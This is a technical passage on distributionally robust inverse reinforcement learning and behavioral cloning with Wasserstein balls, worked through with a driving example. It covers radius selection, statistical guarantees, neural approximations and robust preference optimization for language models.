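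That proof uses a ball so large that the data no longer matter. Smaller balls are often easier to handle, and the approximation in Theorem 6.3 relies on this. It uses the distance of order 2, so the adversary's objective includes a penalty of $\lambda\|x-x_i\|^2$ for moving $x_i$ to $x$. The penalty adds downward curvature, and if the cost function contains no products of signal and response, the objective becomes concave once $\lambda$ reaches the largest eigenvalue of Q. The approximation allows only values of $\lambda$ that make the objective concave. Excluding the smaller values cannot lower the minimum, so the result is an upper bound on the true worst case, which is why Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues call it safe. The learner can compute it with a semidefinite program, a convex program with matrix constraints.

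A one-dimensional case shows when the bound is tight. Let the cost be $x^2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, with one demonstration at 0. The true worst case is $\varepsilon^2$ up to a radius of 1 and is 1 for larger radii. The approximation requires $\lambda\ge1$ and gives $\varepsilon^2$ at every radius. It is therefore exact up to a radius of 1, but at a radius of 2 it gives 4, even though no admissible response has a loss above 1. In general, the learner can check a matrix inequality after solving the program, and if it holds strictly, the solution is exact. The inequality often held in the numerical experiments of Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues when the radius was not too large.

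Corollary 6.2 is more troubling for reward learning, because it concerns rewards that look linear. If the weights on the response depend on the signal, evaluating the worst case is NP-hard again, even with one data point and a feasible set that does not depend on the signal. The loss then contains products of signal and response, and the adversary can change both at once.

### Features that depend on the state

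Whether the exact program applies therefore depends on how the state enters the reward. A reward that adds a term for speed to a term for steering stays within the exact program if the dynamics are linear. A reward that penalizes hard braking more on a wetter road multiplies braking by wetness, so the hardness result applies. If the driver cannot influence the wetness, the designer can prevent the adversary from changing it by giving such changes an infinite cost. The wetness is then a known number for each demonstration, the reward is linear in the remaining variables, and the exact program can be derived as before, with different weights for each trip. This does not help with a product of speed and closeness, since the driver's actions affect both.

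Closeness is not linear, but it is a convex function of the gap as long as the car stays behind the one in front. Theorem A.1 of Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues gives another safe approximation for an agent whose cost is a non-negative combination of convex features. The features must change no faster than the ground metric, which the designer can arrange by rescaling. Like the norm penalty, the approximation lets the adversary choose any feature vector, including vectors that no response produces, so with a fixed starting state the penalty is again $\|\theta\|_*$. Once the car may overtake, closeness rises and then falls along the road, so it is no longer convex and the theorem does not apply.

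Some features record events, such as whether a trip included a near miss. They jump from 0 to 1, so no finite Lipschitz constant bounds them, yet the dual can still be simple. Suppose the reward is −1 for a trip in the set A of near misses and 0 otherwise, and that some path from the common starting state avoids A. The suboptimality loss is then 1 inside A and 0 outside. If A includes its boundary, the formula of Blanchet and Murthy for worst-case probabilities gives

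$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max\big(1-\lambda\,d(\tau_i,A),\,0\big)\Big\},$$

where $d(\tau_i,A)$ is the distance from the trip to the nearest path in A. The adversary turns the trips closest to A into near misses until the budget runs out. If four trips lie at distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and the radius is 0.5, it can afford all of the nearest trip and half of the next, so the worst-case share of near misses is 37.5%. The learner needs only the four distances, though finding them may take a search over paths.

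For features with no such structure, the worst-case loss is still convex in $\theta$, because it is the maximum of many convex functions, but the adversary's search is hard. If the designer can list every path, the features are numbers in a table and the dual is a linear program, but the list grows exponentially with the horizon. A sample of candidate paths, combined with a planner that computes the best return, gives a lower bound on the worst case, since the adversary may have better options outside the sample. A Lipschitz constant for the loss gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are close, the designer knows the worst case well enough without solving the adversary's problem exactly.

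## Choosing the radius and what it guarantees

If the radius of the Wasserstein ball is chosen by trial and error, the ball acts as a regularizer, and its benefit has to be tested on later data. Showing that the ball contains the true distribution of demonstrations also gives an upper bound on the loss on future demonstrations. For whole trajectories, however, the published radius for this bound shrinks too slowly with more data to be useful in practice. Guarantees that cover less than the full distribution of trajectories need far fewer demonstrations.

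### A ball that contains the true distribution

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues distinguish the distribution of the recordings, $P_{\rm in}$, which may include measurement noise, from the distribution of clean demonstrations that the learner wants to predict, $P_{\rm out}$. A certificate is a number $\hat J_N$, computed from N recordings, that satisfies

$$\Pr\Big[\rho^{P_{\rm out}}\big(\ell_{\hat\theta_N}\big)\le\hat J_N\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\beta,$$

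where $\hat\theta_N$ is the learned reward. The probability refers to the draw of the N recordings, so with $\beta=0.05$ the bound fails for at most one dataset in twenty.

Their Proposition 4.4 gives a radius that produces such a certificate, under three main assumptions. The recordings are independent draws from $P_{\rm in}$. The tails of $P_{\rm in}$ are light, in the sense that $\exp(\|\xi\|^a)$ has a finite mean for some a > 1, where $\xi$ is a recorded signal-response pair. This holds for Gaussian and for bounded quantities. Finally, the designer knows a number $\varepsilon_0$ with $W_1(P_{\rm in},P_{\rm out})\le\varepsilon_0$. For a ball of order 1 and pairs with $k>2$ coordinates in total, the ball then contains $P_{\rm out}$ with probability at least $1-\beta$ if

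$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_N(\beta),\qquad \varepsilon_N(\beta)=\Big(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2N}\Big)^{1/k},$$

provided that N is at least $\log(c_1/\beta)/c_2$. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on k, a and the mean of $\exp(\|\xi\|^a)$.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. The clean distribution is within $\varepsilon_0$ of the noisy one by assumption. The noisy distribution is within $\varepsilon_N(\beta)$ of the empirical one with the stated probability, by a known result on how fast an empirical distribution converges to the distribution it was sampled from.

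Once the ball contains $P_{\rm out}$, the worst-case loss of every candidate reward is at least its true loss. This includes the reward the learner chooses, even though the choice depends on the data, so the minimum of the robust problem is an upper bound on the chosen reward's true loss. In the driver example with three real paths and $\varepsilon=1$, the learner chooses $w=0.5$, with a worst-case loss of 0.5. If the true distribution of trips lies within distance 1 of the empirical distribution of the four recorded trips, future trips fall short of the best return by at most 0.5 on average, as measured by the learned reward.

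The argument works for CVaR as well as for the mean. For rewards with curvature $\gamma>0$, which excludes linear rewards, the certificate and the ordering of the losses together also bound the average squared prediction error by $2\hat J_N/\gamma$.

If the recordings have no noise, any limit point of the learned rewards as $N$ grows minimizes the true risk, provided that the failure probabilities $\beta_N$ have a finite sum and the radii still shrink to zero. Both conditions hold for $\beta_N=\exp(-\sqrt N)$. More than one reward may minimize the true risk. For example, every $w$ between 0.5 and 1.5 does if the driver is always brisk.

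The bound $\varepsilon_0$ has to come from outside the data. For additive sensor noise it can come from the sensor's specification, but that doesn't cover a consistent error by the demonstrator. Suppose the driver always follows more closely than intended, which raises the closeness feature by 0.05 per step and its total by 1.0 over 20 steps. If the goal is to predict this driver, the error belongs to $P_{\rm out}$ and needs no allowance. If the goal is to drive as the driver intended, $\varepsilon_0$ must be at least 1.0 when the ground metric compares feature totals. More recordings neither reduce nor reveal this error, because all of them contain it. A larger ball doesn't correct it either, because it is still centered on the tailgating trips and extends toward closer following as well as toward safer driving.

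### Why whole paths need so many demonstrations

Suppose each step of a trip is described by four state numbers and two action numbers. With T = 20, a path has 120 coordinates, and the sampling part of the radius shrinks like $N^{-1/120}$. Halving it takes $2^{120}$, or about $1.3\times10^{36}$, times as many demonstrations. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% increases the radius by less than 1% if $c_1$ is at least 1, because the logarithm is under the same 120th root. The proposition gives no values for $c_1$ and $c_2$, so a designer can work out how the radius changes with N but not how large it is.

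The slow rate isn't an artefact of the proof. Suppose paths are spread evenly over a cube with 120 coordinates, each between 0 and 1, and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. Every path is then within 0.5 of the center. With 100 recorded paths, at least half of all new paths are still more than 0.47 from every recorded one. With a million, that distance only falls to 0.44.

N is the number of trajectories, not time steps. A hundred trips of 20 steps contain 2,000 state-action pairs, but the pairs within a trip depend on one another, and the loss applies to a whole trip. Even the trips may not be independent. Ten recordings of one driver on one evening reflect the same mood and traffic, so they provide less information about other evenings than ten recordings from different days would.

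Real driving fills far less space than the cube, which reduces the number of demonstrations needed. Under deterministic dynamics, the starting state and the actions determine the path, so 44 numbers describe a trajectory, 4 for the starting state and 40 for the actions. If the ground metric compares only these numbers, halving the radius takes $2^{44}$ (about 18 trillion) times as many demonstrations.

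The problem would be much easier if the driver were perfectly consistent. Suppose the driver always takes the same path from a given starting state, and that changing the starting state by some distance changes the path by at most L times that distance. Then any transport plan between two distributions of starting states gives a plan between the corresponding path distributions that moves each piece of mass at most L times as far. The error in the path distribution is therefore at most L times the error in the distribution of starting states. With four coordinates, the error in starting states shrinks like $N^{-1/4}$, so 16 times as many trips halve the bound. However, L can be large when early differences grow along the trip, and the example driver isn't consistent in this sense because he took two different paths from one starting state.

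An adapted ball, which accounts for the information available partway through each path, needs at least as many demonstrations as an ordinary ball. The adapted distance between two distributions is never smaller than the ordinary distance, so the adapted ball's radius cannot shrink faster as demonstrations are added.

### Guarantees for feature totals

With a linear reward and a common starting state, the suboptimality loss depends on a path only through its feature total, so the ball can contain distributions of totals instead of distributions of paths. For ten features, Proposition 4.4 then gives a radius that shrinks at a rate of $N^{-1/10}$, so halving it takes 1,024 times as many demonstrations. That factor is still large, but it no longer depends on the horizon.

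For the mean loss, even the distribution of totals is more than the learner needs. If $\bar\Phi$ is the average of the recorded totals and $\mu$ is their true mean, the true loss of a reward differs from its average recorded loss by

$$\theta\cdot(\bar\Phi-\mu)\ \le\ \|\theta\|_*\,\|\bar\Phi-\mu\|.$$

The right-hand side is the norm penalty with $\varepsilon=\|\bar\Phi-\mu\|$. So if the radius is at least as large as the error in the mean, the penalized loss is an upper bound for every $\theta$ at once, whether or not the ball contains the true distribution.

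Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent, bounded quantities strays from its mean, gives such a radius. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, each total lies between 0 and T, and with probability at least $1-\beta$ all d average totals satisfy

$$|\bar\Phi_j-\mu_j|\ \le\ T\sqrt{\frac{\log(2d/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

With T = 20, d = 10, N = 100 and 95% confidence, every average total, which can range from 0 to 20, is within 3.5 of its true mean. Under the ℓ∞ metric on totals, the true mean loss is then at most the recorded average plus $3.5\,\|\theta\|_1$. Quadrupling the number of demonstrations halves the 3.5. This bound is a direct application of Hoeffding's inequality, not a published theorem about trajectories. It covers the mean loss but not CVaR, which depends on the whole distribution of losses. It also requires the full norm penalty. If the adversary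 may use only real paths, the worst-case loss can be smaller than the penalized loss, and is then no longer guaranteed to exceed the true mean loss.

The table compares the rates for the various quantities, for balls of order 1.

| What the learner has to estimate | Coordinates | Error shrinks like | Demonstrations needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of whole paths | 120 | $N^{-1/120}$ | 1.3 × 10³⁶ times as many |
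| Distribution of starting states and actions | 44 | $N^{-1/44}$ | 1.8 × 10¹³ times as many |
| Distribution of feature totals | 10 | $N^{-1/10}$ | 1,024 times as many |
| Mean feature totals | 10 | $N^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as many |

Even at the fastest rate, the radius needed for a guarantee can be too large to be useful. In the maximum-entropy example with two features and four trips, a radius of 0.5 was enough to push the weight on closeness to zero, but Hoeffding's inequality gives a radius of 14.8 for the same data. Reducing that radius to 0.1 would take about 88,000 trips. The bound is conservative because it allows for totals anywhere between 0 and 20. But even if future trips varied only as much as the four recorded ones, the average closeness total of four trips would have a standard error of 1.3, still well above 0.5. Four trips are therefore too few to support a preference about closeness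 with any confidence.

Robust Wasserstein profile inference gives a similar radius under a weaker requirement. It uses the smallest radius at which the ball contains, with the desired confidence, some distribution that makes the true parameter optimal, whether or not that distribution is the true one. In maximum-entropy learning with unrestricted totals, the true weights are optimal for a distribution Q if the mean totals under Q equal those that the weights predict. Shifting all recorded totals by the same vector produces such a Q at the smallest possible Wasserstein distance from the data, $\|\bar\Phi-\mu\|$. The radius is therefore again the error in the mean, which Hoeffding's inequality bounds. This calculation assumes that the driver chooses paths as the maximum-entropy model describes.

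Chaouach and colleagues describe a wider line of work that fits the ambiguity set to a specific optimization problem, so that the rate at which the radius shrinks doesn't depend on the dimension. They note that the dimension remains a problem when a designer solves several optimization problems under the same uncertainty, as in model predictive control and dynamic programming. For example, the radius for mean totals gives a guarantee for a loss that is linear in the totals, but it gives none if the designer reuses it to bound the frequency of near misses.

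Their own remedy is to use a separate ball for each independent component, which preserves protection for a broad class of losses. If the random part of a trip consists of independent disturbances with six coordinates per step, each ball's radius shrinks like $N^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times as many trips. If the disturbances also have the same distribution at every step, and the designer can work them out from the recordings, each time step counts as a sample of that distribution, and 100 trips supply 2,000 samples. Human decisions rarely meet these conditions.

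### When the starting state varies

If trips start in different states, the best attainable return varies too, and the mean totals no longer determine the average loss. The learner can still avoid the dimension of the path by considering how many rewards it has to choose from. Suppose there are M candidates, each with $\|\theta\|_1\le1$, so that the suboptimality loss lies between 0 and T. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all of them together, gives

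$$\mathbb E[\ell_\theta(\tau)]\ \le\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_\theta(\tau_i)+T\sqrt{\frac{\log(M/\beta)}{2N}}\qquad\text{for every candidate }\theta,$$

with probability at least $1-\beta$. Ten weights with 100 values each make at most $10^{20}$ candidates, but only the logarithm counts. With T = 20 and 95% confidence, the last term is 9.9 for 100 trips and 0.99 for 10,000. Rewards between the listed values add a little more, because the loss changes by at most $T\,\|\theta-\theta'\|_1$ between two rewards.

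*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* uses the same strategy for a published result about worst-case losses. Let $\mathcal R_\varepsilon(\theta)$ be the worst-case expected loss of a parameter over the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the true distribution of the experts' noisy decisions, and let $\theta^\star$ minimize it. The learner has only the ball around the data, and its choice $\hat\theta_N$ minimizes the worst case there. Theorem 3.5 then bounds the excess risk. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

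$$\mathcal R_\varepsilon(\hat\theta_N)-\mathcal R_\varepsilon(\theta^\star)\ \le\ \frac{H}{\sqrt N}+3(B+R)^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Here B bounds the size of any feasible decision, R bounds the size of any noisy decision, and H doesn't depend on N or $\varepsilon$. The proof covers the parameter set with small balls and relies on nearby parameters having similar losses, so its complexity term depends on the number of parameters.

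The excess-risk bound can be large even though it looks dimension-free. The loss is at most $(B+R)^2$, so for N = 100 and 95% confidence the second term alone is 41% of the largest possible loss. The bound also compares the learner with $\theta^\star$, the best parameter against an adversary with a fixed radius, rather than with the parameter the experts use. If the two differ, more data bring the learner's worst-case risk closer to that of $\theta^\star$ but may not bring its parameter closer to the experts'.

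The theorem also needs strongly convex objectives. Its loss is the distance to a predicted decision, and strong convexity keeps that decision from jumping when the parameter changes slightly. With a linear reward the predicted path does jump, as the driver's does at w = 0.5, but the suboptimality loss changes gradually, so the bound for M candidates still holds.

### Picking the radius by cross-validation

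In practice, designers choose the radius by its performance on held-out data. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues split the demonstrations into five parts, or fewer when there are fewer than five demonstrations. For each part, they train on the others at eight radii between 0.0001 and 0.5 and record which radius gives the lowest loss on the part left out. They then train on all the data using the average of these radii.

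Their first experiment has an agent with a linear cost who responds to random signals. The true weights lie near a nominal set that the learner knows, and each recorded response is chosen at random from those whose cost is within 1 of the minimum. The learner trains on ten responses and is tested on 1,000 new ones without errors, and the results are averaged over 100 random problems. One baseline, the variational-inequality method, minimizes the average first-order loss. For linear costs and feasible responses, this is the same as the robust method with a radius of zero. The other baseline, the bilevel method, minimizes the average squared prediction error.

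The robust method's average suboptimality was 12% to 28% lower than the variational-inequality method's across all 25 combinations of 10 to 50 signal variables and 10 to 50 decision variables. Its advantage in squared prediction error was smaller. The error fell from 0.61 to 0.56 in the smallest problem, and the rounded results show no difference in the largest. The bilevel method found no feasible solution with more than ten demonstrations, even with only ten signal and ten decision variables. Where it did run, it predicted less accurately than the robust method, although it minimizes prediction error directly. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the bilevel loss, since the solver had a limit of 2,000 iterations.

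In a variant, the same errors come from the agent's own carelessness, and the learner tries to predict the careless decisions. The robust method uses the bounded-rationality loss with the correct tolerance. Its average suboptimality was 29% to 60% lower than the baseline's, but the baseline had no information about the tolerance, so we cannot attribute the whole improvement to the ball. The baseline predicted the responses slightly better in most cases.

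In the second experiment, a consumer buys ten products at varying prices, and a learner fits a quadratic utility to 20 observed purchases. The experiment also includes the suboptimality loss without a ball, which separates the effect of the ball from that of the loss. Each cell gives the average suboptimality on new data, followed by the average squared prediction error.

| Imperfection | First-order loss, no ball | Suboptimality loss, no ball | Suboptimality loss with ball |
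|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, all recorded purchases feasible | 0.32; 1.3 | 0.086; 0.47 | 0.079; 0.39 |
| Noise, some recorded purchases infeasible | 0.092; 0.63 | unbounded | 0.040; 0.24 |
| True utility not quadratic | 0.83; 2.8 | 0.62; 2.4 | 0.60; 2.2 |

In the first and last rows, most of the improvement comes from changing the loss. Adding the ball lowers suboptimality by a further 8% and 3%, and prediction error by 17% and 8%. In the middle row, ordinary fitting fails because an infeasible purchase can have a negative loss, and scaling up the utility lowers that loss without limit. The robust method avoids this because its adversary may use only feasible purchases. In individual problems, the best radius was usually the smallest one for which the ball wasn't empty.

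That last finding is the most relevant to trajectories, because noisy recordings of them are rarely feasible. It suggests setting the radius only slightly above the average distance between the recordings and their nearest feasible trajectories. However, the evidence comes from purchases with noise of at most 0.1 per product, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on trajectories.

The radii in these experiments come from cross-validation, not from Proposition 4.4. The paper calls the optimal value at the cross-validated radius a "certificate", but none of its theorems shows that this value bounds the true loss with a stated probability. The experiments report average losses, not how often the bound held. A designer who wants a guarantee after cross-validation can hold out some demonstrations until the end. For a single, finished reward with $\|\theta\|_1\le1$, T = 20 and 100 held-out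 trips, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true mean loss is at most the average on those trips plus 2.4. This bound needs no Wasserstein ball and doesn't depend on the dimension of a path, but the learner can't train on those 100 demonstrations.

The experiments in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* are weaker evidence about choosing a radius. In a synthetic problem with two quadratic objectives and ten repetitions, the robust method predicted new decisions better than ordinary fitting, especially when it had few observations. But the reported radius is the one of five candidates with the lowest prediction error, which a learner couldn't have known in advance. A second experiment inferred the expected returns of four securities from 20 investors' portfolios. The robust estimate of the trade-off between risk and return came closer to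 the true one. The algorithm needed eight rounds of adding worst-case decisions to its constraints.

Cross-validation on trajectories should hold out whole trips. If steps from one trip appear in both the training and held-out sets, the learner can do well on the held-out steps by memorizing neighboring steps, and the chosen radius will be too small. If the data cover several drivers and the learner is meant for new ones, it is safer to hold out all of a driver's trips together.

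A handful of trips may also be too few for cross-validation to tell the radii apart. In the running example, with the weight on progress fixed at 1 and only real paths in the support, cross-validation leaves out each of the four trips in turn. Without the reckless trip, the learner has only brisk ones and chooses w = 0.87, which gives the reckless trip a loss of 2.21. Without one of the brisk trips, it chooses w = 0.5, which gives the omitted trip a loss of 0. The average loss is 0.55 for every radius above 0 and up to 2, so cross-validation cannot choose among them.

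### What a certificate leaves open

A low certificate means that demonstrations like the recorded ones are nearly optimal under the learned reward, but that reward may still be wrong. If the driver's true penalty on closeness is 1.4 and every trip is brisk, the learned weight w = 0.87 has a true loss of zero, and with enough data the certificate can approach zero too. Yet on a road where the possible totals are (14, 2) and (16, 4), the learner earns a true return of 10.4, while the driver would have earned 11.2. The certificate applies only to the distribution of starting states and traffic that produced the demonstrations.

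A low certificate also does not show that a policy that optimizes the learned reward will do well, even on the same road. At w = 0.5, brisk and reckless tie, so a driver who is always brisk has a suboptimality loss of zero. A planner that maximizes this reward may break the tie in favor of reckless every time. If the true penalty is 1, the planner earns 9 per trip, while the driver earned 12. The loss does not reflect this difference because it is computed on the demonstrations with the learned reward, while the quality of a policy depends on the true reward.

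Matching features does bound the true return. With deterministic dynamics and a single starting state, the robust maximum-entropy model keeps its mean feature totals within $\varepsilon$ of the recorded averages, under the ℓ∞ metric. If $\varepsilon$ also covers the sampling error, the model's totals are within $2\varepsilon$ of the driver's true means. Its expected return is then within $2\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_1$ of the driver's for any true linear reward $\theta$, even if the learned weights are wrong. With ten features and 100 trips, $2\varepsilon$ is about 7, out of a possible 20. The guarantee holds only if the learner draws its paths from the model, because a planner that always takes the path with the highest learned return can have very different totals.

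## Neural policies and rewards

If a neural network supplies the reward or the policy, the adversary's objective is generally no longer concave, so the exact program for linear rewards no longer applies. Duality still holds, so the worst case still reduces to choosing a multiplier λ and searching over paths once for each demonstration. But each search now has many local maxima, and a 20-step trip with six numbers per step gives it 120 dimensions. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) proves that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, a common piecewise-linear type. A search that stops at a local maximum below the global one underestimates the worst case, so the learner no longer has a guaranteed upper bound on its loss.

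When the reward is a network, a planner may also miss the best path. The computed suboptimality loss is then too low, even before the adversary changes anything.

### Fixing the price and moving each demonstration

Sinha and colleagues fix the price instead of the radius. With half the squared Euclidean distance as the transport cost, each demonstration gets the robust loss

$$\phi_\lambda(\tau_i)=\sup_{\tau}\Big[\ell_\theta(\tau)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\tau-\tau_i\|^2\Big].$$

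Suppose the gradient of the loss changes by at most C per unit of distance. The loss then curves upward at a rate of at most C, while subtracting the transport cost adds downward curvature at a rate of λ. If λ exceeds C, the penalized loss has a single peak, which gradient ascent from the demonstration reaches quickly. The method requires a Wasserstein ball of order 2, because plain distance has no such curvature. It also requires smooth activations, because no finite C exists for a network with kinks.

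In each round of training, the learner picks a demonstration, perturbs it by gradient ascent to maximize the objective, and then updates the network on the perturbed path as if it were a recorded demonstration. The update can ignore how the maximizing path changes with θ, because small changes to the path at the maximum leave the objective unchanged to first order. In the reported implementation, this procedure took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

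For a ball of order 2 and radius ε, every λ ≥ 0 gives an upper bound:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_2(Q,\hat P_N)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_Q[\ell_\theta(\tau)]\ \le\ \frac{\lambda\varepsilon^2}{2}+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\phi_\lambda(\tau_i).$$

The bound is exact when ε equals the root-mean-square distance the demonstrations moved. But it requires finding the true peaks, and designers rarely know C for a network. Sinha and colleagues suggest checking the curvature at each data point, but this gives little information about the points in between. If λ is too small, the ascent may stop at the wrong peak. The average loss on the perturbed paths is then only a lower bound on the worst-case loss for the distance the paths moved.

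These numbers are easy to check for a policy with a single weight k. Let s be the car's distance from the lane center and a the steering correction, and let the policy predict −ks. At one recorded moment, s = 1 and the driver steers back with a = −0.5. With k = 0.8, the prediction is off by 0.3, half the squared error is 0.045, and C = 1 + k² = 1.64. At λ = 5.48, the adversary moves the demonstration by 0.1, and the bound for ε = 0.1 is exact at 0.0916. At λ = 3, the bound is 0.114, which is valid but looser. For λ below 1.64, the bound is infinite.

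If the adversary can change each step independently, a longer horizon does not make this search harder for behavioral cloning, because the loss is a sum over steps and C is the largest curvature at any one step. However, the search may then produce trajectories that the dynamics do not allow. Letting the adversary change only the starting state and the actions avoids this, but small changes may then grow along the trajectory and increase C.

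### Penalizing the input gradient

A cheaper approximation skips the search. If the loss were linear around each demonstration, the adversary would push every path along its gradient, and steeper paths further. The result is the ordinary loss plus a penalty:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_\theta(\tau_i)+\varepsilon\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\|\nabla_\tau\ell_\theta(\tau_i)\|_2^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The gradient is with respect to the recorded states and actions, not the network's weights. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) relies on an earlier theorem that justifies the penalty for balls of order 2. If the radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, the penalized minimum differs from the robust one by an amount of order $1/N$. This is an asymptotic approximation, not a bound. At a fixed radius, the penalized loss is lower than the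 robust loss if the loss is convex in the path and higher if it is concave, and for a neural loss it can be either.

For the suboptimality loss with a common starting state, the penalty limits how steeply the learned reward changes around the demonstrations. A linear reward has the same slope everywhere, so if the metric is the Euclidean distance between feature totals, the formula gives the exact norm penalty $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2$.

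One training step for the steering policy goes as follows:

1. The error is a + ks = −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, and the ordinary loss is 0.045.
2. The gradient of the loss with respect to (s, a) is (0.24, 0.30), which has length 0.384.
3. At ε = 0.1 the penalty is 0.038, so the penalized loss is 0.083. The exact worst case is 0.092.
4. The derivative with respect to k is 0.30 for the loss and 0.147 for the penalty. With a learning rate of 0.1, k falls from 0.8 to 0.755. Without the penalty it would fall to 0.77.

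Software computes the same quantities for a network, but step 4 takes longer because it requires differentiating a gradient. For a whole trajectory, the gradient length is the square root of the sum of the steps' squared gradient lengths. If all 20 steps had this error, the loss would be 0.9, but the penalty at the same radius would be only 0.17.

The penalty has a serious weakness in cloning with squared error. At k = 0.5 the policy fits the recorded action perfectly, so the error and its gradient are zero, which makes the penalty zero too. The exact worst-case error is still 0.006. A large network can fit every demonstration perfectly, and the penalty then disappears however wildly the policy behaves between them. Gradient ascent from the demonstration also does not move, because the gradient there is zero. Starting the ascent from a randomly displaced path avoids this, and penalizing the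 slope of the policy itself would keep the penalty from disappearing when the fit is perfect.

### Robust learning from preference pairs

Most recent tests of Wasserstein-robust learning with large networks concern language models rather than driving or robotics. Instead of demonstrations, the data are pairs of responses to a prompt, with a label for the response that a person or a scoring model preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on these labels without first learning a separate reward. For a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, it minimizes

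$$-\log\sigma(M),\qquad M=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y^+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y^-|x)},$$

where σ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\rm ref}$ is the model before this training, and β controls how far the new model may stray from it. Xu and colleagues put the Wasserstein ball around the empirical distribution of labelled pairs and minimize the worst-case loss. Each labelled pair takes the place of a trajectory, and the rest of the construction is unchanged.

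Their guarantee covers log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in known features apart from a normalizing term. Let $\theta^W$ minimize the worst case around the true distribution and $\hat\theta_n$ the worst case around n pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\|\hat\theta_n-\theta^W\|_2^2\ \le\ \frac{K}{m}\sqrt{\frac{8\log(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where K bounds the loss and m measures how sharply the loss rises around its minimum. The error in the weights therefore shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many pairs. Ordinary DPO needs only 4 times as many. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could close the gap.

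The bound's constants are also large. With β = 0.1, weights of length at most 1, ten features of length at most 1, and the most favorable data those features allow, K/m is about 950. At 95% confidence, the bound then adds no information until n reaches about 1.7 million. The theorem also assumes that the pairs differ in every feature direction under every distribution in the ball, which rules out large balls. It applies to the exact robust minimizer, but the algorithm uses the gradient penalty.

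In one experiment, the researchers trained small GPT-2 models on preferences that favored fearful text and tested them as the preference shifted toward anger. Ordinary DPO deteriorated, while the Wasserstein version and a KL version, which gives more weight to pairs with high loss, stayed stable. In another, both robust versions beat DPO on all five reward objectives tested, three of which played no part in training. The results on general benchmarks favor the KL version:

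| Model size and method | Instruction following | Mathematics | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO with early stopping | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 1B, Wasserstein (radius setting 0.01) | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 1B, KL (temperature 0.05) | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 3B, Wasserstein | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| 3B, KL | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

The team ran only the KL version on an 8B model because of the compute required. These results don't show whether the KL or Wasserstein ball is better, since the Wasserstein version used a local approximation. Its penalty cannot represent a flipped label, for example, because a label doesn't change gradually.

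*TPO* (2026) handles flips directly. In a simple version of the idea, the adversary may flip the label of each pair with probability up to ρ. A flip raises the loss from −log σ(M) to −log σ(−M), a difference of exactly M, so the worst-case loss is

$$-\log\sigma(M)+\rho\max(M,0).$$

Increasing M always lowers the ordinary DPO loss. The robust loss has its minimum at M = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), or about 2.2 for ρ = 0.1, so minimizing it does not make the model completely confident in any label. *TPO* perturbs prompts through their embeddings, the vectors that represent text inside the network, and keeps the responses fixed.

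The ball can also surround the reward, as in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The paper compares maximizing the worst-case reward with minimizing the worst-case regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the same reward. Minimizing worst-case regret gave a peak score of 1.43 on a held-out reward, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for the standard algorithms GRPO and PPO. Maximizing the worst-case reward reached only 0.79, so a Wasserstein ball can make a learner worse than no ball if the objective is too pessimistic.

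*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) instead uses a total-variation ball to guard against changes in the mix of prompts. Total variation measures how much probability moves but not how far, so it needs no distance between texts.

### States that the learner's own errors produce

A cloned driver's errors compound as they lead it into unfamiliar states. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* recalls a classic bound on the resulting loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the learner errs in a share e of the states the expert visits, its return over T steps falls short of the expert's by at most T²e. A learner can reach this bound. Suppose it errs only at the first of 20 steps, with probability 0.2, and never recovers. Its average error rate over the expert's states is 1%, but it loses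 4 of a possible 20 on average. If a ball of distributions contains the expert's state distribution, the worst-case error over the ball is an upper bound on e, but the bound on the loss still includes the factor T².

A Wasserstein ball includes states near the recorded ones, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the adversary has no data on what the driver would have done in those states. If it moves a state and keeps the recorded action, the learner is trained to treat that action as correct in the new state too.

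The steering policy shows how badly this can go. Suppose the driver always corrects half of the car's offset, so k = 0.5, and the typical (root-mean-square) offset is 0.1. Treat each step as a separate demonstration, and let the adversary move states but not actions, in a ball of order 2. For k between 0 and 0.5, the worst-case root-mean-square error is

$$0.1\,(0.5-k)+\varepsilon k.$$

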